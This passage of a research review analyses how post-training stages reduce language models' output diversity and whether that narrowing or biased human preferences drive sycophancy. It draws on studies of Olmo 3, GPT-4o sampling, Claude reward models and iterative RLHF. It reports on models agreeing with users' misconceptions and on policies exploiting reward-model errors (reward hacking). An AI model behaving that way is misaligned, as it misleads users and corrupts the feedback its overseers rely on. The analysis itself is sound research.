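Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models themselves, which avoided the problem of undisclosed training. They compared how well SFT, RLHF and best-of-N handled unfamiliar inputs and how varied their outputs were. For summarisation, PPO reduced diversity within and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that the same experiments found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following.

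The loss of variety across prompts is the more informative of the two summarisation results. Different texts need different summaries, so this loss suggests that PPO pushed the model towards a common style or template. The loss within prompts might mean only that each text has few good summaries and PPO found them. The instruction-following result shows that PPO doesn't always cause a measurable loss of variety.

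PPO normally starts from an SFT model, so comparing the two measures only the diversity lost during PPO and leaves out any lost earlier. If SFT removes half of a base model's diversity and PPO removes a fifth of what remains, the comparison with SFT shows a 20% loss, while a comparison with the base model shows a 60% loss. A study that starts measuring after SFT can therefore make PPO look like the main cause, though in this example it accounts for only a sixth of the total loss.

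Later studies compared more stages and reached different conclusions about where the largest loss of diversity occurs. Karouzos and colleagues cite one that found the steepest drop at DPO for stories, another that attributed the loss to the reward step for creative tasks, and a third that attributed it to SFT for reasoning. These findings can all be correct if the stage with the largest loss depends on the training data and the task.

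### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tested that possibility with 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which ranged from mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and questions about values. They measured diversity within each prompt mainly by the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers. They also measured variety of wording, contradiction between answers and the effective number of different meanings.

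All the checkpoints descend from one base model, through three lines of training:

- Think learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint. Its developers fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning steps, before DPO and reinforcement learning.
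- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO. Six versions applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The table gives each stage's average effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened at SFT. Instruct also lost more at SFT than at DPO on average, although Karouzos and colleagues describe it as collapsing at DPO. DPO removed more of Instruct's diversity than SFT did on six of the 15 tasks, including two sets of news summaries and two of mathematics problems. The averages fit a milder claim, that DPO mattered far more for Instruct than for Think.

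The two SFT figures are not independent, because Instruct's SFT started from the model that Think's SFT produced. That model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%, so a second round of SFT on different data restored some of the variety that the first had removed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the first drop to the narrow range of answers that two related teacher models produce. The wider range of sources in Instruct's data probably explains much of the recovery, although retraining a collapsed model may also increase its diversity.

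Some of the diversity lost at SFT may come from the preference training of other models. Instruct's examples include text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If preference training had already narrowed those models, a model trained to imitate them would inherit the narrowing, and the loss would appear at SFT even though preference training caused it. Janus similarly suspected that text-davinci-002 had been trained on samples from RLHF models.

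DPO may have had little effect on Think's diversity because earlier training had already made the model's answers nearly alike, leaving little diversity to remove. The effect of reinforcement learning also varied with the starting point and the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base level and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37%.

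RL-Zero kept most of its diversity partly because training changed it less. Its versions answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. But large gains from reinforcement learning don't always reduce overall variety. One version trained longer on code solved about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and its answers there were more varied than the base model's.

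The loss of diversity also depended somewhat on the kind of reward. RL-Zero kept 99% of its diversity on average when the reward checked whether an answer followed formatting instructions, and 88% when it checked whether a program ran correctly.

Reinforcement learning in these lines relied on verifiable rewards, and none of them used PPO with a learned reward model. Olmo 3 therefore shows that a model can lose most of its variety without PPO, but not how much it would have lost with PPO.

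### Which answers disappeared

Losing wrong answers isn't mode collapse, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone for six tasks with checkable results. The share of the loss that remained differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three mathematics sets | 57–64% |
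| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Nearly all the measured narrowing on HumanEval came from losing faulty programs, while most of the narrowing on IFEval came from losing acceptable responses.

Majority voting helps less when a model's outputs are narrower. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to about 80%, because its wrong answers varied while the right one recurred. The same procedure raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points, because Think was already right 93% of the time and further samples mostly repeated the first.

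Open-ended tasks have no list of correct answers to filter by. On a story-writing task, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. A judging model still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A reader who wants one story would probably welcome less variety in exchange for a better story, but someone who wants 16 different ideas might not.

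On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested subjects, the Think and Instruct lines both kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, while the reverse was true of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which perspectives disappeared, or whether Think's contradictions reflect several viewpoints or inconsistency.

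The researchers also checked whether Think's reasoning steps made its final answers more alike. When they suppressed the reasoning, diversity stayed about the same on most tasks, while accuracy fell. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and not in the answer format. In their summarisation results, however, diversity roughly doubled on all three tasks without reasoning, although the summaries also became much worse. Some of that added variety was probably poor writing, but "no recovery" is too strong a description of these results.

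Sampling settings don't explain the overall loss either. The researchers used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, while the base model's developers recommend 1.0. The base model's answers would have been somewhat more varied at 1.0, so the comparison probably understates the gap a little.

### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it settled on B, so the instruction affected its choice, but it could not produce the requested split across separate calls. When they asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, GPT-4o gave the correct 70–30 split.

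GPT-4o also failed to choose randomly when asked to. It picked 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10. When 42 was forbidden, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. For some targets, the top option's log probability was more than 14 units above the next one's. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

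Jang and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions to see where the failure comes from. They scored each model with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual probabilities. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. A coin that should be fair but lands heads 85% of the time scores 0.35. The table gives averages over five target distributions.

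| Model | Training after the base stage | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RLHF-based | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | SFT, no RLHF | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | several stages, including DPO | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's error more than doubled even though it was trained without RLHF, so again PPO cannot be a necessary cause. The base models each failed on two of the five targets. The size of the increase is weak evidence of which method does more harm, because the three model families also differ in data and architecture.

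In the previous generation of Olmo models, which allows a cleaner comparison by stage, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT and DPO raised it by about the same amount, and reinforcement learning added roughly a third as much as either. In Olmo 3 Think, by contrast, DPO removed little diversity and reinforcement learning restored some. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so there may be no single answer to which stage reduces diversity most.

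Two further tests tie the effect to instruction tuning rather than to more training in general. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained further from the same base on trillions of tokens of non-instruction text, and its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203. Jang and colleagues also added varying amounts of the difference between the tuned and base Qwen2.5 weights to the base model. The error was 0.198 with none of the difference, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The prompt stayed the same, so the change in weights must have caused the increase.

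Collapse also affects questions of opinion. Researchers sometimes use language models in place of survey respondents, describing a person and asking the model how that person would answer. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 pairings of a persona with a survey question, 50 times each, and in 57% of the pairings it gave the same answer every time. Each persona specified only six traits, such as age, education and party, and people who share those traits disagree, though a single real person might be that consistent. In a larger test on 100 survey questions, answers pooled across personas differed from the real results by an average distance of 0.46. Asking the model to estimate the distribution of answers directly reduced that distance to 0.22.

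These tests use short answers from a fixed list, so they don't measure how varied a model's advice or essays will be. They do show that a model can lose variety in its answers without losing knowledge. It may give one opinion nearly every time and still describe the others accurately when a user asks what people think.

### Narrower than people, or more varied

A model's answers can also be compared with people's instead of a base model's, which is more relevant when the model simulates survey respondents. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes this comparison using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people split evenly between two answers and the model splits 90–10, the collision probability is 50% for people and 82% for the model (0.9² + 0.1²). Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives a ratio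 of 1.64. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and a higher ratio means they vary too little.

The study tested two small instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level.

For programming, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions to the same problems. Programs from both Gemma models varied less than the human solutions, but programs from both Qwen models varied more, including those from Qwen3.5-4B, which had been too uniform on surveys. Some of the extra variety may have come from errors, since the human programs had all passed their tests while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

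Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's typical ratio came within 10% of 1 on every survey. Small amounts of data could first move a model further from the human level. Early in fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

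This helps to interpret the loss of variety during SFT in Olmo 3. Given enough examples, imitation brings a model closer to the variety in its training data. Survey answers from thousands of people contain wide disagreement, but millions of answers from two related models may contain very little.

### How much PPO is still in use

PPO's practical difficulties gave developers an early reason to look for alternatives, but replacing PPO doesn't by itself protect diversity. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tried PPO across a range of training settings, and 37% of the runs broke down with exploding losses. The reward increased in only 15% of the PPO runs, compared with about 85% of runs with their replacement, which samples a batch of answers, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest and fine-tunes the model to imitate it. They still added a KL term, because they expected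 that imitating the top-scoring answers without one would cause much the same collapse.

Several of the open models above did not use classic PPO-based RLHF. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Mistral-7B-v0.3 used only SFT, according to its public description, and Qwen2.5's pipeline includes DPO. Jang and colleagues call Llama-3.1 "RLHF-based", but that label covers more than one algorithm, so it doesn't establish that Meta used PPO.

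Developers can replace PPO with another algorithm and keep the learned reward model, or keep PPO and reward only answers that a program can check. These changes are easy to confuse. A model trained with GRPO against human preferences may narrow much as one trained with PPO does, because both learn from the same kind of reward. A small set of open recipes can't show how often commercial developers still use PPO with a learned reward, or which other methods they combine it with.

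Olmo 3's developers didn't use PPO, so it didn't directly contribute to the narrowing of that model's outputs. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, PPO further reduced output diversity on one kind of task but didn't meaningfully reduce it on another. Estimating PPO's general share of the narrowing would require a direct comparison with DPO that measures diversity from the base model onwards. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Karouzos and colleagues ran one.

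## The view that narrowing drives sycophancy

On this view, narrowing causes sycophancy because a model that settles on one kind of answer stops giving the others. If agreement is among the kinds that score best, the model will stop giving corrections, qualified disagreement and neutral surveys of opinion, and will go from tending to agree to always agreeing. If the view is right, anything that narrows a model's answers, including PPO, should make it agree more.

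### From a tendency to a rule

Suppose a user states a mistaken opinion and asks for comments. The reference model agrees in 40% of its answers, corrects the user in 30%, disagrees with qualifications in 20% and surveys the arguments neutrally in 10%. Raters prefer agreement to each alternative by 55% to 45%. If we treat each kind of response as a single answer, the optimal policy agrees in 45% of its answers at β = 1, 83% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05. Slocum and colleagues write that RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference", which in this example is the 55% preference for agreement.

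Users who ask more than once would notice the difference. Someone who asked the reference model the question three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one answer that didn't simply agree. At β = 0.05, the chance would be about 8%.

By the same arithmetic, optimisation would also amplify a small preference for correction. If raters preferred correction to each alternative by 55% to 45%, β = 0.05 would raise correction from 30% to 96% and cut agreement to about 2%. The strength of optimisation affects how far the model moves, and the raters' preference determines whether it moves towards or away from agreement.

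Narrowing contributes more to sycophancy if the raters have no such preference. Suppose they like friendly agreement and tactful correction equally, but the supervised model agrees more often. Training can widen an early lead, so agreement could crowd out correction even with an unbiased reward. The optimum would keep the supervised model's ratio of agreement to correction, so training would have to depart from the optimum, as it probably did in some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs.

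For narrowing to cause sycophancy, agreement would also have to be more likely than other kinds of response early in training. A model can instead collapse onto a neutral survey of views, as text-davinci-002 did when asked about bugs.

### Who has made the argument

Explicit arguments that narrowing causes sycophancy are scarce. Phan (2026), an independent researcher, comes close in *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models*, which proposes that sycophancy, confident fabrication and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) may be symptoms of a single pattern. In this account, a post-trained model that encounters uncertainty "descends the nearest low-entropy slope", and the kind of uncertainty determines which failure results.

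On this view, a model might adopt a user's wrong answer because it is uncertain, training has made "I don't know" an unlikely reply, and the user's suggestion is the easiest confident answer to give. This explanation fits hard questions better than cases where the model reliably answers correctly until the user asks "Are you sure?", unless the challenge itself creates the uncertainty.

Elsewhere the link mostly appears as a passing remark or an analogy. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance paper, remarks that optimisation pressure "gradually internalizes agreeability as a latent objective". It explains this by saying that agreement often does better on preference metrics, which is closer to the view that biased preferences are the source. A blog post, *Sycophancy Is Not What You Think It Is*, states the analogy most directly: "Collapse is convergence on repetition. Sycophancy is convergence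 on approval." But two processes can both converge without either causing the other.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that narrowing and sycophancy are a single process. In conversations between language models, the models' contributions converged on a narrow range of meanings. The conversations stayed just as narrow after the researchers substantially weakened a pattern of internal activity linked to matching a stated opinion, which suggests that sycophancy was not the main cause of the convergence. However, the experiment tested whether agreement causes narrowing and involved no preference training, so it leaves open whether narrowing causes sycophancy.

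Other work separates the two problems or places the collapse outside the policy. Casper and colleagues list sycophancy among the problems with human feedback and mode collapse among the problems with the policy, which can arise even when the reward accurately reflects people's evaluations. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) places the collapse in the reward signal, proposing that the same reward mixes dissatisfaction with incorrect content and social discomfort. A policy trained on that reward could then learn to avoid contradiction as if it were a kind of error.

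### Two users with opposite views

The main objection to the causal view is that a fully collapsed model gives everyone the same answer, while a sycophantic model changes its answer to suit the user. An invented example shows how to measure this difference. Two users ask the same question, whose answer is either A or B. One says she believes A, the other says he believes B, and each is equally likely to ask next. The table compares three policies.

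| Policy | Entropy for one user | Entropy across both users | Information about the user's view | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| Always agree | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Answer at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

The information column shows mutual information, which is the entropy across both users minus the entropy for one user. It measures how much someone would learn from the answer alone about which user had asked. If the model always agrees, the answer reveals the user's view completely.

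A model that always answers A and a model that always agrees with the user both have zero within-prompt entropy, so they would look equally narrow in a study that only repeats each prompt. But the model that always answers A has collapsed completely without becoming sycophantic, since it contradicts everyone who believes B. If A is true, it is also right every time. The information measure detects whether answers depend on the user's view but not the direction of that dependence, so a model that always contradicted the user would also score one bit.

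Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, describe a similar pair of users. If an assistant adapts to each of them, its answers look varied when researchers pool them, but each user gets their own view back. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested values, both models shifted towards the user's view and scored poorly on whether they revised their positions for good reasons. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the failure is not too narrow a range of views overall, which counts against treating sycophancy as a simple lack of variety.

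### Collapse onto a rule

A defender of the causal view can reply that a model may collapse onto a rule, such as "agree with the user", instead of a single answer. The user's stated view is part of the prompt, so the most probable answer can be A for one user and B for another. Training also adjusts the same parameters on thousands of prompts, so the model may well learn "agree with the user", which can raise the score on many questions, more easily than "answer A", which helps with one.

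Models do collapse onto rules of this kind. In Jang and colleagues' 70–30 test, for example, GPT-4o settled on whichever option the prompt made more likely.

In the two-user example, narrowing and sycophancy can be the same change. If training starts from random answers and raises the share that agree with the user from 50% to 90%, entropy for one user falls from 1 bit to 0.47, while information about the user's view rises from 0 to 0.53 bits. If training instead raises the share of A to 90% for both users, entropy for one user falls by the same amount, but information stays at zero. Within-prompt diversity therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, but diversity across users does, because it stays at its maximum in the first case and falls in the second.

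The reply answers the objection but weakens the causal view. It explains how a narrow model can be sycophantic, but not why the rule is to agree with users rather than correct their mistakes. Something has to make agreement the best-scoring or most common response on many prompts. If the preference data do that, the account becomes very close to the second view, in which biased data favour agreement and optimisation amplifies that bias.

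There may also be more than one rule. According to *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), several modes of sycophancy have separable internal representations, though they produce text so similar that even strong language-model judges struggle to tell them apart. By default, the model in that study was closer to conflict avoidance than to approval-seeking. A rule such as "avoid conflict" could produce agreement on some prompts and a vague survey of opinions on others.

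### When narrowed answers train the next reward model

Developers often repeat RLHF, collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model on them and optimising the policy again. Narrowing can then affect the reward itself, which is the strongest argument that narrowing causes sycophancy.

In the earlier example of the user with the mistaken opinion, with β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4 if raters keep preferring agreement by 55% to 45% and each round's KL penalty is measured against the previous round's policy.

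| Stage | Share of answers that agree | Pairs in which exactly one answer agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 48% |
| After round 1 | 83% | 28% |
| After round 2 | 97% | 5% |
| After round 3 | 99.6% | 0.7% |

A comparison can show whether raters prefer agreement only if exactly one of the two answers agrees with the user. After three rounds, 10,000 comparisons would include about 70 such pairs. If the reward model had overrated agreement, or if new raters cared more about accuracy, the data would contain little evidence of either. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that reward errors can accumulate and become hard to correct "once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives". In this loop, narrowing can make the original error last, though it doesn't create it.

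Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse a related loop in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. A policy exploits the reward model's errors and produces poor answers with high scores, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. They call this "alignment collapse", which doesn't refer to a loss of variety.

They treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then fits the data that the policy has produced. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, φ*(θ) for the reward model's parameters after retraining, and J for the KL-penalised objective. The full effect of a change in the policy is:

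dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, is the effect of the policy's answers on the next reward model. Standard iterative RLHF, with PPO or a similar algorithm, leaves out the second term.

A simplified version shows what the missing term does. If an answer has a true value U and the reward model gives it a score r, the term adds this correction to the reward:

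−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

The factor ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on an answer would change its own score. The correction lowers the reward of an overrated answer and raises that of an underrated one. An overrated answer tends to lose its advantage once the reward model has trained on it, so taking retraining into account reduces the policy's incentive to produce it. The proposed method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds this correction with an adjustable weight. Since U is unknown in practice, another version of FPO estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update.

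Whether FPO would reduce sycophancy depends on what it treats as the true value. When the reward model learns from comparisons, that value is the raters' actual preference, and the correction is proportional to the gap between it and the preference the reward model predicts. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time and the reward model predicts 55%, the gap is zero and FPO changes nothing. FPO can therefore counter a reward model that exaggerates the raters' preference for agreement, but it doesn't remove that preference.

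Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO on numerical problems. In one, a policy searched a ten-dimensional space for a known target, with a small neural network as the reward model. Under ordinary training, the policy moved towards the target and then drifted away, but under FPO it reached the target. Enlarging the reward model from 32 to 256 units per layer largely stopped the drift. Keeping all the earlier training data also let the policy approach the target under ordinary training. This may matter for the narrowing argument, because old comparisons date from when the policy's answers were still varied.

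The language-model test used a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and no human raters. The policy generated eight short answers to each of 500 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each, so the method was best-of-N selection, not PPO. Because a frozen copy of the same model supplied the preferences, based on the probability it assigned to each answer, a "better" answer was roughly a more typical one.

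The researchers then compared the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A judging model chose FPO's answers over those from ordinary training in 63% of decided cases when FPO could use the frozen model's preferences, and in 55% when FPO had to estimate the error.

The paper mentions sycophancy but doesn't measure it. An appendix calls sycophancy "an optimal strategy" for a policy that can steer its reward model, which seems hard to reconcile with the main argument that collapse comes from ignoring steering. The most relevant data come from 59 TruthfulQA questions that a model had classified as either deceptive or related to sycophancy and safety. On these, FPO won 43 comparisons and lost 13 with access to the preferences, and won 21 and lost 17 without it. The difference without access could easily be due to chance.

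No test changed a user's stated opinion to see whether the answer changed with it, and none measured diversity. The comparisons also paired each of the policy's answers with one from the frozen model, so the training data never narrowed as much as in the table above. The experiments support the existence of a loop in which reward errors persist, but they don't show that narrowed data make a model more sycophantic.

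*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a set-up closer to classic RLHF, with PPO as a common choice of optimiser and a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Researchers could give the gold model a known, slight preference for agreement and check whether repeated rounds of RLHF exaggerate it.

### Predictions that separate the views

If narrowing itself drives sycophancy, stronger optimisation should increase sycophancy whatever the reward favours. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove instead that sycophancy increases when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers, and they report that differences in reward predict the direction of change. Training with a reward that favours correction would distinguish the two explanations, because only the reward-based one predicts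 that sycophancy will fall. A reward that scores agreement and correction equally would be a fairer test of the narrowing view, since any increase would have to come from something like an early lead for agreeing answers.

If narrowing drives sycophancy, narrower models should also be more sycophantic, both between models and between training stages of the same model. There should be no consistent relationship if the two effects are separate. A correlation alone would be weak evidence for the causal view, because heavy preference training could produce both effects. A very narrow model that readily corrects its users would be evidence against the causal view. The comparison has to include users with opposing views, because repeated answers to one prompt don't show whether the model gives everyone the same answer or agrees with each user.

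Finally, restoring diversity should reduce sycophancy even if the preference data stay the same. This is the most direct of the three tests because it changes the supposed cause. The model has to vary the positions it takes, since a model that agrees in 16 different wordings is still sycophantic. Choosing positions at random isn't enough either. In the two-user example, switching from constant agreement to random answers cuts agreement from 100% to 50%, but the model still gives the wrong answer half the time. It also now contradicts the user who is right as often as the user who is wrong.

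## The view that biased preferences drive sycophancy and optimisation amplifies them

Narrowing alone doesn't explain why a model would come to agree with users rather than correct them. On the second view, the cause is in the preference data. People who compare answers slightly favour the ones that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and optimisation turns a slight preference into a strong tendency. Some of these steps have better evidence than others.

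### What people's comparisons reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for such a preference in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 judge how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written, funnier or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ had a value of +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. A logistic regression then predicted which answer people had chosen:

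P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and each weight α measures how much a feature counts. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 features capture most of what a reward model could learn from these comparisons.

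Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. All else equal, no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points.

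A preference only six points above even (56–44) corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. At the optimum, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 11 for β = 0.1 and by about 124 for β = 0.05.

Not all of this preference for agreement is a bias. GPT-4 had to judge which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and an answer that respects a preference may simply be what the user wanted, such as a vegetarian recipe for someone who asked for one. The regression shows that people reward agreement in general, but not how often they reward it when the user is wrong.

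### Persuasive agreement against correction

To test that case, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as "all rocks are solid". In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of answer: a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", a correction that explains the mistake, and a persuasive paragraph supporting the misconception.

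The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 considered most likely to be true, the sycophantic paragraph scored higher 45% of the time.

Five crowd workers also compared each explained correction with its paired sycophantic paragraph, without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

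The researchers deliberately made the sycophantic answers hard to beat. They instructed a model to deceive and used a reward model to pick the best of its 4,096 attempts. The bare correction was a single sentence, so the 95% figure may largely reflect a preference for a full paragraph. The 45% figure is more informative because both answers gave reasons, although only the sycophantic one was selected this way.

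The crowd workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they weren't choosing answers to have their own messages confirmed. Some may have shared the misconception, and others may have found the false argument convincing. Raters who don't want flattery can therefore still reward sycophancy if they can't tell that the agreeing answer is wrong.

### Some kinds of sycophancy rose and others fell

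Sharma and colleagues then measured how sycophancy changes when a model's answers are selected or trained with such a reward. To test selection, they used best-of-N sampling, drawing up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and keeping the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. As they drew more answers, the selected one became less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user had suggested (answer sycophancy) or to repeat a user's false attribution of a poem (mimicry sycophancy).

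The researchers also began the reward model's input with an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. The ordinary reward therefore favoured sycophancy more than it had to, even where using it to select answers reduced sycophancy.

Claude 2's reinforcement learning had a different effect, increasing both mimicry sycophancy and feedback sycophancy, the tendency to praise a text more when the user likes it. Sharma and colleagues report no such rise for answer sycophancy. They repeated the measurement on another model, which had 52 billion parameters and was trained against a different reward model. Feedback sycophancy also rose in that model, as did answer sycophancy, while mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

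Mimicry sycophancy fell under best-of-N but rose under reinforcement learning, although both used the same reward model. The two tests started from different models, so the rise may not be due to reinforcement learning itself. The model was also trained on a broad mix of prompts during reinforcement learning, so habits from other conversations could have carried over to poetry, whereas best-of-N only selects among answers to the prompt at hand.

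In a further test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. When Claude 2's reward model picked the best answer to each, about 75% of the picks were sycophantic. An ideal selector, which takes a truthful answer whenever there is one, reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the samples included a truthful answer but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

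### The change in agreement is a covariance

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how the same kind of optimisation can raise sycophancy in one setting and lower it in another. For a prompt with a mistaken user, let A(y) be 1 if the answer y agrees with the mistake and 0 if it corrects it. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the weight that the optimal policy π* applies to each answer's reference probability. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient; the formulas here keep β as the coefficient.) The share of agreeing answers at the optimum is therefore:

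E_π*[A] = E_ref[A · w] / E_ref[w]

Subtracting the reference model's own share, E_ref[A], gives the change:

E_π*[A] − E_ref[A] = Cov_ref(A, w) / E_ref[w]

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. The right-hand side depends only on the reference model's answers and their rewards, so in principle researchers could predict the direction of the change before training.

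Because A is either 0 or 1, the covariance has a simpler form. Let p be the reference model's share of agreeing answers, m₁ the average weight of those answers, and m₀ the average weight of the correcting ones:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E_ref[w]

Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the reference model never or always agrees with the user's mistake. A model that almost always states a fact correctly, whatever the user believes, has almost no agreement to amplify.

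When optimisation is weak, β is large and the weight is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then approximately:

p(1 − p) · (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers) / β

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt. Under weak optimisation, agreement rises where the tilt is positive and falls where it is negative.

### The same concentration can produce opposite behaviour

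Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. At β = 0.5, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e⁵, or about 148. If correcting answers score 0.5 higher instead, optimisation divides the odds by the same amounts. The table also gives the entropy of the model's choice between agreeing and correcting.

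| β | Agreement if agreeing answers score higher | Entropy | Agreement if correcting answers score higher | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 0.88 bits | 30% | 0.88 bits |
| 0.5 | 54% | 1.00 bits | 14% | 0.57 bits |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.12 bits | 0.3% | 0.03 bits |

At β = 0.1, both models in this example have lost nearly all variety in the position they take. One almost always agrees with the mistake, while the other, which varies even less, almost always corrects it.

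Sycophancy can also grow without narrowing. When agreement rises from 30% to 54%, entropy rises too, because the reference model mostly corrected users, while the new model agrees with them about as often as it corrects them. A study comparing the two models would find more sycophancy and more varied positions.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with a weight that depends only on an answer's rank. If U(y) is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y, the change in agreement is N · Cov_ref(A, U^(N−1)). In the example, keeping the best of four answers raises agreement from 30% to 76% if agreeing answers score higher, and lowers it to 0.8% if correcting ones do. A score gap of 0.005 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.5, as long as every answer of one kind scored above every answer of the other.

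The reward tilt predicts agreement less reliably when optimisation is strong. In the example, the weak-optimisation formula predicts 51% agreement at β = 0.5, close to the true 54%, but an impossible 135% at β = 0.1. When rewards vary within each group, the tilt can even mispredict whether agreement rises or falls, because a small β gives enormous weight to the highest-scoring answers.

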